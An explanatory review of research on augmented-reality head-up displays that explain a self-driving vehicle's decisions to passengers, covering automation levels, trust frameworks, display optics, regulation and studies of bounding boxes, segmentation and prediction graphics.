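# Augmented-reality head-up displays that explain an automated vehicle's decisions to its passengers

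## Passengers, automated vehicles and the displays that address them

An augmented-reality (AR) head-up display projects graphics into the view through a vehicle's windshield so that they appear attached to objects on the road, for instance a frame around a pedestrian or a coloured strip along the lane the vehicle will take. Carmakers and researchers developed these displays for drivers. Some researchers now study whether the displays can explain a self-driving vehicle's actions to its passengers.

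In a typical case, a robotaxi, which has no human driver, brakes hard halfway down a city street and moves off again a few seconds later. The passenger in the back looks up from a phone, but the road ahead seems clear and there is no driver to ask. The car may have braked for a child who stepped out between two parked cars and back again, or its software may have mistaken a plastic bag for something solid. The passenger can't tell which, although the first is a reason to trust the car more and the second a reason to trust it less. People seem to want explanations most at such moments. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024), a review of research on vehicles that explain their behaviour, cites a 2020 study by Shen and colleagues in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies call for an explanation, and agreed less that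 ordinary driving does.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which differ for the vehicle's occupants mainly in who has to watch the road. At level 2, the car can steer and keep its distance, but a human driver must watch the whole time and remains responsible. At level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to watch or take over. The vehicle handles its own failures, stopping if necessary, but drives only within set limits of area, weather or type of road. A robotaxi that serves part of a city with nobody at the wheel is level 4. A level 5 vehicle has no such limits.

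Vezzani, Strada and Bottino (2026), in *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles*, group the levels of automation into three human roles: the active driver (levels 0 to 2), the fallback-ready user (level 3) and the passive user (levels 4 and 5). They reviewed 117 publications and found that research on graphics that appear attached to the road deals mostly with active drivers.

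A supervising driver needs information to act. If a display frames a pedestrian the driver had overlooked, the driver can brake. Vezzani and colleagues cite a study of drivers in which a head-up display cut the time needed to perceive a risk by 63 percent and reaction time by 35 percent. A level 4 passenger has no brake pedal, so reacting faster would not help. Vezzani and colleagues conclude that passive users do not need this kind of safety support because the vehicle has taken over the task. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues take a similar view of level 5, where they say transparency mainly serves trust, comfort and the experience of the ride.

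These displays probably offer passengers more than comfort, because passengers still decide whether to get in, whether to send a child alone, and whether to press the button that asks the car to stop. A passenger who mistakes an ordinary manoeuvre for a malfunction may stop the car in an awkward place, and one who fails to recognise a malfunction may stay in a car they ought to leave. Both mistakes come from misunderstanding what the vehicle is doing, which a display might correct. Researchers have to ask passengers what they felt and understood, or infer it from their behaviour, because they can't measure the benefit by timing a response. This makes the evidence on passengers softer than the evidence on drivers.

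### Detection, prediction and planning

A display can draw on three stages of the driving task. In one example, a delivery van has stopped at the kerb. A cyclist is riding close to the kerb towards the back of the van, and a robotaxi is following the cyclist a few car lengths behind.

During detection, the software finds the van and the cyclist and works out each one's position and speed. During prediction, it estimates what other road users will do next. The van is blocking the cyclist's path, so the cyclist will probably swing out into the lane within a few seconds. During planning, the software chooses the vehicle's own movement, which here means slowing down, staying behind the cyclist and passing later. On the windshield, detection might appear as a frame around the cyclist, prediction as an arrow that curves out around the van, and planning as a coloured strip on the road that ends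 well short of the van.

A passenger who sees only the frame can tell that the car has detected the cyclist, but may still find the braking odd, because at that moment the cyclist is at the edge of the road and in nobody's way. A passenger who sees only the strip can tell that the car is about to slow down but has to guess why. In this scene, the car brakes because of its prediction about the cyclist. Not every decision depends on a prediction, however. When a car stops for a fallen branch, it doesn't need to predict anything, and a frame around the branch fully explains the stop.

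A display can show these three stages even if the software is not divided into three matching parts. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to the driving decision, to the United Nations group that drafts rules for automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the paper's concerns include limited visibility into how such a model decides. In a vehicle of that kind, the frame, arrow and strip may be a reconstruction made for the passenger.

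### Mental models, situation awareness and trust

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system can do, how it works and how it will behave. For example, a passenger may expect a robotaxi to slow down beside parked vans because someone might step out from behind one. The passenger keeps this mental model after the ride, and it can be wrong for years without the passenger noticing.

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. In the street with the van, it means noticing the cyclist, understanding that the van blocks the cyclist's way, and expecting the cyclist to swing out. This knowledge goes out of date within seconds.

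Tekkesinoglu and colleagues follow the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust can vary with the situation, so the same passenger may trust a car on a dry motorway and distrust it in a snowy side street.

Calibrated trust matches how capable the system is. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and undertrust falls short of it. Researchers therefore cannot use a questionnaire about feelings to determine whether trust is calibrated unless they also know how well the system performs.

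A passenger's mental model, situation awareness and trust can vary independently, as two passengers in the same robotaxi illustrate. Anna has ridden in it many times and knows that it hangs back behind cyclists near obstacles, but she is reading and hasn't noticed the cyclist ahead, so her mental model is good but her situation awareness is poor. Ben, on his first ride, has watched the cyclist from the start and expects the cyclist to swerve. His situation awareness is good, but his mental model is wrong because he believes that an operator in a control room is steering the car. Both feel entirely safe. Whether their trust is calibrated depends on how often the car misjudges a cyclist, which neither can observe from the seat.

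Experience corrects trust to some extent. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues write that trust grows or holds steady while a system performs reliably, and can be revised once it makes errors. But the failures that matter most in a robotaxi are rare, and a passenger learns almost nothing about them from ten smooth rides. A display therefore strongly influences a passenger who has little other evidence. This influence is the reason to use a display, but it is also a risk, because raising trust helps a passenger only if they trusted the vehicle too little to begin with.

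### How the image gets onto the road

In a head-up display, a small projector creates an image, and mirrors or other optics direct the light to a transparent surface, often the windshield. The surface reflects the image towards the viewer, who can still see the road through it. A conventional head-up display shows flat symbols, such as the current speed, at a fixed place on the glass. An AR head-up display moves its graphics so that they stay aligned with objects outside. A windshield display does the same across the whole windshield.

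The picture seems to float in front of the car, at a distance from the viewer called the virtual image distance. Design guidelines reported by Vezzani and colleagues recommend a distance of 12 to 15 metres and a brightness above 10,000 nits, many times that of an ordinary screen, so that the graphics remain visible in daylight. One fixed distance cannot suit every object. If the display frames a pedestrian 40 metres away, the viewer's eyes angle inward as they would for an object at 40 metres but focus on the picture at 15, and this mismatch can strain the eyes and disturb depth perception. Engineers are working on optics with several image distances, but no single design has become standard.

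The field of view is the angle that the picture covers. In most current systems, commercial and experimental, it rarely exceeds 20 degrees. A picture 20 degrees wide and 15 metres away spans about 5.3 metres, or roughly a lane and a half. If it is centred straight ahead, it reaches ten degrees to either side, so a pedestrian standing four metres to the side of the car's path falls outside it once the car comes within about 23 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, the frame around the pedestrian would vanish a little over 1.5 seconds before the car drew level, when a nervous passenger would most like to see it.

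The eye box is the small region of space from which an eye can see the picture. The optics aim the light at where the driver's head normally is. Someone who leans out of the eye box loses sight of the edge of the picture, then all of it.

Registration is the alignment of each graphic with the object it refers to. The system achieves this by tracking the viewer's eyes, estimating the vehicle's position, building a model of the surroundings from cameras, laser scanners (lidar) and other sensors, and correcting for the time these steps take. Delay matters most in bends. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second and the graphics lag by a tenth of a second, they sit two degrees off, which is about a metre at a distance of 30 metres. Heavy rain and fog degrade both lidar and cameras, so the graphics may be least accurate in the conditions that worry passengers most.

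Registration is also correct for only one pair of eyes. If the system places a frame correctly for a person in the driver's seat, someone whose head is a distance *s* to the side sees the frame miss its object by *s* × (*D*/*v* − 1), where *D* is the distance of the object and *v* the virtual image distance. With heads 0.7 metres apart, a virtual image at 15 metres and a pedestrian at 45 metres, the frame appears 1.4 metres to the side of the pedestrian, where it may surround empty pavement or another person. The error disappears only when the virtual image is at the same distance as the object.

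The present technology offers very little to a passenger in the back seat, because the eye box is in the front of the car. An optical system that reached the rear seats would need to register a separate picture for each passenger. The windshield also fills less of a rear passenger's view. A pane 1.4 metres wide covers about 80 degrees for an eye 0.8 metres behind it, but only about 45 degrees from 1.7 metres, and the front seats hide some of that. Even for drivers, fully registered displays remain uncommon in mass-produced cars. Volkswagen's ID.3 and ID.4 and the Mercedes S-Class project guidance that follows the lane, but Vezzani and colleagues left these systems out of their review because neither company has published enough to show to what extent the graphics are registered.

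They also doubt that passengers need registration. As people become less involved in the driving, precise alignment may matter less, and a simpler display may work as well or better. This is a conjecture based on few studies, but it suggests a fair test for the designs in this field. Passengers should understand more from a frame on the windshield than from the same frame in a picture of the road on an ordinary screen.

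### Why the studies simulate the display

Full windshield displays for passengers are very hard to build, so researchers usually simulate them. Vezzani and colleagues counted 65 studies that used only virtual reality, which they define broadly to include desktop driving simulators, headsets and complete car bodies on moving platforms. Another 19 used only questionnaires, pictures, videos or interviews, 8 used only road tests, and 7 combined two methods. Researchers rely on simulation partly because the optics are difficult and laboratories can buy few level 4 and 5 vehicles. Simulation is also safer, and it lets them repeat an event, such as a child running into the road, in the same way many times.

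Displays work better in simulation than in real vehicles. In a headset the frames sit exactly on their objects, cover the entire windshield and never lag, so a good result shows what a perfect device could do. Vezzani and colleagues therefore want experiments at every stage to include the real limits of alignment, delay and field of view. Passengers may also react differently in simulation. People who know that nothing can happen to them may not feel the worry that an explanation is supposed to relieve. Many set-ups also have no moving platform, so participants see the road slow down without being thrown against a seat belt. This is a serious gap for research on hard braking, because the jolt is what makes the passenger look up. Missing motion can also cause sickness, which may remove from the sample people who are uneasy as passengers in real cars. Some researchers get round part of the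 problem with a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which participants experience real motion because a hidden person drives the vehicle while they believe, or agree to imagine, that it drives itself.

### What robotaxi passengers see in 2026

The robotaxis on the road use plainer displays. In May 2026 Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced that the first members of the public would ride in the Ojai within weeks. Waymo is an American robotaxi company, and it designed the Ojai for ride-hailing from the start, with three large LED screens in the cabin. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), from July, what each screen shows depends on which seats are occupied. A passenger alone in the right rear seat, for example, gets the full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two show a simplified trip status or the music. The screens cover trip information, media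 and cabin settings. The car also has a voice assistant, which has no access to real-time driving data. A Calm Mode dims the passenger's screen and leaves only minimal trip information. Waymo's older Jaguar I-Pace cars do not get the new features, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi*.

Neither Waymo announcement mentions a head-up display, and the July one, which describes the new interface, does not list an explanation of the vehicle's manoeuvres among the features. Calm Mode shows passengers less, on the assumption that some of them relax more easily that way. Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese operators may show their passengers something different, but it is not established that any of them uses an AR head-up display. The optics of these displays give some reason to doubt it, at least for the back seat.

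### Whether the law requires an explanation

European Union rules require a fully automated vehicle to give its passengers safety information, but not to explain its driving. The rules are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March 2026. Annex II of the 2022 text calls for "adequate information" to occupants where safe operation or a safety hazard requires it. The vehicle must also alert them immediately to major failures, announce that it is about to bring itself to a safe stop, and give them a way to request one. The annex does not require the vehicle to explain ordinary manoeuvres, so a robotaxi can brake hard and drive on without telling its passengers why.

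The UN regulation on automated driving systems is not yet in force. A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, Regulation No. 185 will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The rules require manufacturers to give users clear guidance on how the system works and on its limits, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation. Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* reports that passengers in vehicles without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop. The United States is working on voluntary guidance. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, has listed the human-machine interface as a possible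 chapter and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

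## Where the design principles come from

Four of the ideas used in displays for passengers come from a master's thesis about drivers. In *Creating Appropriate Trust for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ekman and Johansson (2015) asked how a self-driving car's displays, controls and voice could give its driver a level of trust that matches what the car can do. Ekman, Johansson and Sochor (2018) published the resulting framework as a journal article, *Creating Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicle Systems*. In *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, Morra, Lamberti and colleagues (2019) designed a windshield display for level 4 and 5 passengers around four factors from the article.

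### Three phases and twelve factors

The framework covers a person's dealings with a car from the first advertisement to routine use. In the pre-use phase, the person first hears about the car without looking for information, and later asks a dealer or an owner about it. The learning phase starts with the first physical contact and lasts until the person knows how the system works. Ekman and Johansson divide this phase into eight events that follow the order of a single trip: getting in, switching the car on, driving manually to a road where the automation works, handing over control, riding in autonomous mode, taking control back, driving manually to the destination and getting out. The performance phase consists of routine use, changes of context such as a new road or a software update, and incidents such as a sudden stop.

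Trust depends on different things in each phase. Before first use, a manufacturer should raise trust only to the level people need to use the system properly, so an advertisement should not show a system designed for motorways driving through a city centre. During the learning phase, feedback from the car should move trust towards the system's actual competence. Afterwards, trust depends mainly on performance and stays fairly stable until something unexpected happens. Ekman and Johansson drew this as a curve based on their interpretation of earlier research, and did not measure anyone's trust over time. The curve still matters for display design, because a newcomer needs to see what the car intends, while an experienced user may find the same messages annoying and want to switch some off.

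They collected twelve factors from the literature and assigned them to the thirteen events.

| Factor | What it means | Where it applies in the 2015 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model | The person forms a workable idea of the system | Both pre-use events |
| Expert/reputable | The system comes across as competent | Both pre-use events; getting in, switching on, both handovers, autonomous mode |
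| Common goals | Person and car share an aim, such as saving fuel | Both pre-use events; handover to the car, autonomous mode, second manual drive |
| Training | Instruction before and during use | Asking a dealer or owner; incidents |
| Anthropomorphism | The car has a name, a voice or a face | All eight learning events; incidents |
| Two-way communication | Person and car exchange messages | No event by name |
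| Adaptive automation | The system adjusts itself to the person | The six learning events between getting in and getting out; routine use |
| Customization | The person chooses the settings | The same events as adaptive automation |
| Feedback | The system continuously reports what it is doing | The same six learning events; all three performance events |
| Why and how information | Reasons for an action and the way the car will carry it out | Both handovers, autonomous mode; incidents |
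| Uncertainty information | The system shows when it is unsure | Handover to the car, autonomous mode; changes of context |
| Error information | An explanation after something has gone wrong | Incidents |

The earlier studies had often dealt with one factor at a time, and the framework's main contribution was to bring the factors together. How they act in combination remained unknown, and in 2018 Ekman and colleagues listed both this question and testing the whole framework as future work. The list of factors was not final either. When Ekman (2020) restated the results in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Automated Vehicles*, he sorted eleven factors into four groups and left out two-way communication.

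### What trust rests on

The framework relies heavily on Lee and See, who in 2004 distinguished three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. A robotaxi passenger might trust the car because twenty rides went well (performance), because they know it slows beside parked vans that block its sensors (process), or because they believe the company puts safety ahead of punctuality (purpose). According to Lee and See, trust is more stable when it rests on several of these bases rather than one.

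Morra and colleagues quote a more specific claim from the same work, that trust based on understanding an agent's motives is "less fragile" than trust based on its reliability. This is plausible because a passenger who knows why the car stops can see the first violent stop as a harsher form of its usual behaviour, while one who knows only that past rides were smooth has to treat it as a break with the record. Lee and See also warned that trust based mainly on a system's performance in normal situations may collapse in abnormal ones, which is partly why Morra and colleagues put sudden hazards into their simulated ride.

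The claim about motives fits people better than cars. Ekman (2023) points out in *User trust here and now but not necessarily there and then* that present automated systems have no intentions of their own, so "purpose" has to refer to what the designers intended. A frame around a pedestrian gives a passenger some idea of the process behind a stop, but it doesn't show whether the company tuned the car to be cautious or to finish trips quickly. Lee and See's work therefore supports windshield explanations mainly through its claims about process, and its remark on motives supports them less than it first appears to.

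### From twelve factors to four

Morra and colleagues selected the factors they considered most relevant to the learning phase. They recommend that designers help the passenger form a mental model, make the vehicle seem expert or reputable, give continuous feedback (ideally to two or more senses), and explain how the vehicle is about to act and why. They argue that the learning phase matters most in a simulator test, and none of their participants had encountered a real automated driving system. A single session can only show how newcomers respond, so the method also favoured this phase.

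The selection also involved judgement. The four principles include the mental model but not anthropomorphism, although the 2015 thesis names the mental model only at the two events before use, in the advertisement and at the dealer's, and includes anthropomorphism at all eight learning events. The choice is defensible because Ekman and Johansson also write that a driver in autonomous mode must fully understand what the system does and does not do, and people probably learn much of that by riding.

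Ekman and Johansson deliberately left the display's design open in their framework, so Morra and colleagues took the frames, arrows and coloured strips from seven commercial concepts and demonstrations. Most of the seven showed navigation and driver assistance, such as lane keeping. Those from Waymo and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which were aimed more directly at level 4 and 5 automation, added bounding boxes and predicted movements. The reasons for expecting the display to build trust come instead from research on drivers and other operators.

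Their case for such a display has four premises:

1. People on their first rides lack a mental model of the vehicle.
2. Trust in the learning phase depends on forming one.
3. A display can supply it.
4. The trust that results will survive surprises.

Newcomers may understand these systems poorly. In Ekman and Johansson's user study, nine technically trained people drove a car with steering assistance for the first time. Almost all of them overlooked the small icon that showed whether the car was steering, and one pulled the activation lever and concluded that nothing had happened. However, people who understand a system poorly may still have a mental model of it. The participants expected to find the controls on the steering wheel, and a robotaxi passenger may believe that a remote operator is driving. Ekman and Johansson quote an older description of mental models as often "incomplete, unstable,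 ad hoc and unscientific, even superstitious". If so, a display has to correct wrong ideas as well as fill gaps, which is harder.

The claim that early trust depends on a mental model is hard to reconcile with another part of the thesis. Trust between people usually begins with predictability and ends in faith. Ekman and Johansson report that the order is often reversed with machines, which people trust on faith at first because they expect them to outperform humans or have heard good things about them. A passenger can therefore trust a robotaxi on the first ride without any idea of how it works. The claim is more convincing if it concerns calibrated trust, since a person can hardly match their trust to a system's abilities without some idea of what those are. However, a rise in trust scores does not confirm this version of the claim.

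Morra and colleagues assumed that passengers can form an adequate mental model from the windshield graphics and sounds, introducing the claim with "we postulate". The experiments they could draw on had used much simpler interfaces, which gave either brief spoken messages, as in a study of drivers by Koo and colleagues, or the positions of obstacles. Ekman, Johansson and Sochor found, in what they describe as a first validation test of the framework, that showing people which objects a car has recognised can raise trust, but higher trust does not prove better understanding.

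Studies of other machines gave indirect evidence that trust can survive a surprise. Ekman and Johansson cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes reduced the loss of trust. They also cite Muir and Moray, who found in 1996 that trust began to recover when errors followed a consistent pattern that people could work around, but not when the errors varied. Neither experiment involved passengers, who cannot work around a car's errors and so might be less reassured by knowing the pattern.

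### From the driver's seat to the passenger's

Ekman and Johansson wrote for level 3 on an older NHTSA scale that ran from 0 to 4. As at SAE level 3, the driver must be ready to take back control. A robotaxi passenger never experiences four of the eight learning events, the two handovers and the two stretches of manual driving. Some of the reasons for the remaining advice do not apply to passengers either. Ekman and Johansson recommend continuous feedback partly because it prepares the driver to take over, and they want the driver to stay moderately alert in autonomous mode, whereas a passenger may prefer to sleep. Continuous feedback could still help passengers who want to understand the ride, but that benefit needs its own evidence.

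The user study only weakly connects the two situations. No level 3 car was available, so the nine participants drove a level 2 Mercedes on an ordinary road with little traffic while the researchers interviewed them. For legal reasons, all nine had ties to Volvo, mostly through thesis work. Ekman and Johansson used the results as a guide to where each factor belongs in a trip. They were somewhat reassured that no new factors came up, but the participants were struggling to tell whether the system was on, and people in that position will mostly talk about switches and icons. Some participants disliked having to look down from the road for information. That is a good reason to give drivers a head-up display, but it hardly applies to passengers.

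In the framework, a person who meets an unfamiliar situation returns to a short learning phase, which Ekman later named the re-learning phase. This phase may suit passengers better than the drivers it was meant for. Someone who commutes in their own car on the same motorway will soon leave the learning phase, but an occasional robotaxi passenger may return to it repeatedly if each trip passes through a different district and the car's software has changed since the last one.

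### What the passenger loses

The four principles do not include error information, uncertainty information or training. Error information can't have been left out as irrelevant to newcomers, because Ekman and Johansson call it "especially crucial" in the learning phase. In their example design, the car responds to a very hard stop by showing which sensors triggered the brakes and adding a short explanation. The robotaxi passenger who cannot tell whether the car stopped for a child or a plastic bag lacks this information. Explaining why the car stopped might not settle the matter, since a car that mistakes the bag for something solid would report an obstacle with the same confidence, and someone would have to tell the passenger afterwards that it was a mistake.

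Uncertainty information warns a driver to get ready. Ekman and Johansson's example design blurs the graphics when the sensors do not fully recognise the surroundings. A passenger has nothing to get ready for, but would learn from the blur that the car copes less well in heavy rain, for example, and could consider that before the next trip. Such a display may lower trust. *Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Ekman and Johansson, 2018) lists among earlier findings that people who received uncertainty information in a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues trusted the system less than those who did not. The 2015 thesis cites the same study as evidence that trust became more appropriate. Whether a designer includes this information may therefore depend on whether the aim is to put passengers at ease or to calibrate their trust.

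Passengers need less training than drivers because they have little to operate, but training also teaches people a system's limits in advance, and robotaxi passengers have no dealer to explain them. The mental model could in principle cover these limits, but Morra and colleagues define it as an approximate representation of the system's skills and functions. With both training and information about errors and uncertainty dropped, the four principles emphasise what the vehicle can do over where it fails.

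### Factors as effects

Ekman's doctoral thesis drew on four studies of automated cars, buses and delivery robots and concluded that trust factors deserve consideration but should not be the focus of design. These factors are effects, describing how a person interprets a vehicle's behaviour in a particular setting. The six variables a designer can change are which vehicle it is, what it does, by what means, when, why and where. Users always judged what the vehicle did together with where it happened. For example, late braking might go unnoticed on an empty road but alarm everyone when it happens outside a school.

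On this account, a designer can put two of the four principles on a windshield, namely feedback and how and why information. The other two, a mental model and a reputation for expertise, form in the passenger's mind, where the graphics are only one influence. The way the vehicle drives also influences them, as Ekman had found in a Wizard-of-Oz study on a test track. Eighteen people rode in a car without any graphical display, once with a defensive driving style and once with an aggressive one. Median trust during the ride was 6 out of 7 with the defensive style and 5 with the aggressive one, mainly because the defensive car acted earlier and more calmly, which made it easier to predict. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, participants took it as a sign that the car had detected the person, which is what a bounding box is supposed to convey. Ekman and Johansson conclude that the whole car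 is the interface to its driver or passenger.

However, when a situation felt risky and participants did not know why the car had begun a manoeuvre, their trust fell, and neither driving style made up for it. An explanation on the windshield might have helped, but the study did not include one. All four studies in the doctoral thesis covered only short-term use, so they could not show whether trust becomes as stable in the performance phase as the 2015 curve suggests.

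## What a bounding box tells a passenger

A bounding box on the windshield shows that the vehicle's software has detected something there. A flat rectangle shows the object's direction and apparent size, and a three-dimensional frame also shows its distance and which way it faces. An icon, label or colour code, if included, also shows which class the software has assigned to the object, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car.

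A bounding box shows that the vehicle has detected an object, but not what the software expects the object to do, whether that expectation is right, or whether the vehicle will give way. A vehicle can detect a pedestrian perfectly and still make mistakes in predicting their movement and planning its response. *AR4CAD* (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022) classifies the AR graphics that researchers had proposed for drivers and passengers. It likewise defines a highlight as a graphic that always conveys the vehicle's awareness of an object and adds little or no other information.

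Their classification has four dimensions. Information type separates moving objects, fixed features of a place and the vehicle's own actions. Functionality type separates graphics that instruct a driver from "declarative" ones that only inform. Content reference separates highlighting something in the scene from depicting something that isn't visible, such as a route. Registration type describes how closely a graphic is tied to the scene. The graphic may be attached to an object, placed near the line of sight to it, pointing towards it from inside the car, or unconnected with it.

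In this scheme, a plain bounding box for a passenger is a declarative highlight attached to a moving object. Adding a label with the object's speed makes the graphic partly depicting as well. Müller and colleagues applied the scheme to 65 earlier graphics and classed about 91 percent as instructive, so most of the designs come from work on drivers. A passenger cannot act on a box as a driver can, so its value lies in the information it provides.

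### With a box, without one, and a ball

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a woman at the kerb who is looking at her phone and has one foot over the edge. The display draws a box around her. The same box would appear whether the software predicted that she would step out and was about to brake, or predicted that she would wait and was going to pass her at 50 kilometres per hour. The passenger knows that the car has detected her, which is useful, but has to wait to find out whether it will slow down.

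Now suppose the woman has no box. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, assumed that passengers might take an unmarked object for an undetected one, and therefore proposed marking objects in the side windows as well as on the windshield. Passengers would be right if the display marked everything the vehicle detected. But the designers may have chosen to leave out people who aren't affecting the drive, or the woman may be outside the display's field of view. The car may have detected her in either case, so passengers can learn something from a missing box only if they know the rule for when boxes appear.

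A bounding box is less informative when a ball rolls out from between two parked cars. The software can correctly box the ball and label it "ball" or "obstacle". A careful human driver brakes because a child may run after it, but the software can't draw a box around a child who is still hidden behind a parked car. If the robotaxi stops hard, the passenger sees only a box around a ball and may think the car overcautious. If it steers around the ball instead, the box looks the same, and the passenger can't tell whether the software allowed for a child. The simulated ride of Morra and colleagues includes an easier version, in which a child on the pavement throws a ball into the street and the vehicle brakes and swerves.

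### The interface of Morra and colleagues

Morra and colleagues added several layers to the plain box, some of which give information the box lacks. On their virtual windshield, each object of interest has a three-dimensional box with a white outline. An icon shows what kind of object it is. They chose familiar icons because these take less effort to understand when the screen is crowded. A label gives the object's distance in metres and, where available, its speed, and always faces the vehicle so that the passenger can read it.

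A transparent colour fills the box and changes from green to red as danger grows. If the danger becomes serious enough for a warning, the label also flashes. Morra and colleagues regard the flashing as a "why" explanation, because it points to the object that is about to make the vehicle act. Labels flash more slowly when a traffic light changes or the vehicle recognises a new road sign, so passengers can tell routine driving from an emergency.

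Navigation lines on the road show the routes of the passenger's own vehicle and of other cars. The design assumes that the other cars are connected and transmit their routes, so each line shows a car's actual plan. A robotaxi among ordinary cars would have to estimate their routes, and its lines would sometimes be wrong.

The fill colour depends on a number that Morra and colleagues call the hazard index. The software first works out from the positions, speeds and accelerations of the vehicle and the object whether they could collide, following an international standard for collision warning systems, ISO 15623. If they could, it calculates a warning distance, which is the distance at which someone in the vehicle needs to know about the danger. The index is then

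hazard index = distance to the obstacle ÷ warning distance

and runs from 1 at the edge of the warning zone to 0 at the obstacle. Despite the name, a lower hazard index means more danger.

A simplified calculation, with illustrative figures that do not come from the experiment, shows how the index behaves. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, the warning distance has to cover the reaction time and the braking:

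warning distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 20.8 metres before it starts braking and 16.1 metres while braking, so the warning distance is about 37 metres. The index is 0.81 for an obstacle 30 metres away and 0.27 for one 10 metres away. At 30 kilometres per hour, the warning distance is about 18 metres, so an obstacle 30 metres away would not yet require a warning, and one 10 metres away would have an index of 0.55.

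This formula uses a human driver's reaction time, which Morra and colleagues took from a 1971 study of how quickly drivers brake. A level 4 vehicle's software should react faster. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the warning distance at 50 kilometres per hour would be only about 20 metres. The fill therefore shows how urgent the situation would be if a person were driving. A passenger who sees a box turn red may think the car is running out of room when it can still stop comfortably.

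The colour also reflects a prediction, because it depends on whether a collision is possible. The box around the woman at the kerb could look harmless until her movement put her on a collision course, and would then start to redden. This tells the passenger more than a plain outline would, but it doesn't show whether the car has begun to brake.

Morra and colleagues built the ride in Unity, a game engine that surrounds each object with an invisible volume to calculate collisions. They made these volumes visible and used them as the boxes, instead of using a detector's output. Every box therefore had the right position, size and class, and participants never saw the car miss an object or misplace a box. Participants mostly agreed that the boxes had helped them understand that the car had taken charge of obstacles and handled them appropriately, although a box can only show that the car had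 detected an obstacle.

### Colouring the object instead of framing it

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class. If a display shows the result, each pedestrian appears as a coloured silhouette. This conveys the same basic meaning as a box with a class label, but the colour follows the object's outline. A passenger can see when the software has classified part of a van as a person, or when a colour flickers because the software keeps reclassifying a region, much of which a box would hide.

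Colley and colleagues tested such silhouettes in two online studies. In the first, 32 people watched five films of the same simulated ride, each about 50 seconds long. One film had no graphics. The other four showed the colours either directly on the objects, as on an AR windshield, or in a picture on a tablet in the middle of the car. For each display, one film coloured only moving objects and the other coloured signposts as well.

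The windshield and the tablet showed the same information, so this comes close to a fair test of whether passengers need graphics attached to the road. Participants rated their understanding of the situation higher with the windshield (14.4 on average) than with the tablet (12.6), and they also reported more trust and less mental effort. Colouring both moving objects and signposts on the windshield raised self-rated situation awareness from 16.3 with no graphics to 19.6. Trust rose from 4.29 to 5.17, just short of statistical significance. As in the experiment by Morra and colleagues, the simulation marked every object perfectly.

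The second study applied a real segmentation model, Panoptic-DeepLab, to a film of a ride through the centre of Ulm in Germany. Another 41 people watched the film with and without the colours, for a little over three and a half minutes each time. With the colours, self-rated situation awareness rose from 16.6 to 21.0, but average trust was practically unchanged, at 3.32 compared with 3.31. Participants rated the vehicle better at recognising objects when they could see the colours, but one wrote that the display had revealed "how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the vehicle more without it. Trust may therefore have risen for some people and fallen for others, leaving the average the same.

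Situation awareness improved more consistently than trust, but both studies measured awareness by asking people how aware they felt. Neither tested whether viewers could say where the pedestrians were or which one was about to cross. A viewer who sees coloured figures all around may feel well informed without following the scene any better.

### Adding predictions and the planned path

If a bounding box doesn't show what other road users will do or what the vehicle intends, the obvious remedy is to draw those things too. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) tested this online with 216 people in the United States. Participants watched a ride through Ulm, filmed from the passenger seat, and imagined they were in a highly automated vehicle. Each saw one of eight versions, which covered every combination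 of detection, prediction and planning graphics, including none.

Coloured silhouettes showed what the vehicle had detected. A circle above each pedestrian or cyclist was dark blue if the software predicted that the person would cross, light blue if it predicted that they would stay on the pavement, and yellow if the prediction was uncertain. Rows of arrows showed the predicted paths of other vehicles, and the same kind of arrows showed the automated vehicle's own planned path. Neural networks produced the silhouettes and circles, and the researchers drew all the arrows by hand.

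The prediction graphics made almost everything look worse:

| What participants rated | Scale | Without prediction graphics | With prediction graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 1–20 | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many graphics | 1–7 | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Vehicle recognises all pedestrians | 1–7 | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Vehicle recognises all other vehicles | 1–7 | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Quality of the steering | 1–7 | 5.99 | 5.64 |
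| Showing what the vehicle recognises is reasonable | 1–7 | 5.95 | 5.40 |

Participants who saw the circles thought that the vehicle recognised fewer pedestrians, even though it has to detect a pedestrian before it can predict what they will do and show a circle above their head. They also rated the steering lower, although the film showed the same drive every time. Colley and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences judgements of others. Viewers may have compared the circles with their own sense of who was going to cross, noticed mistakes, and rated the vehicle lower overall.

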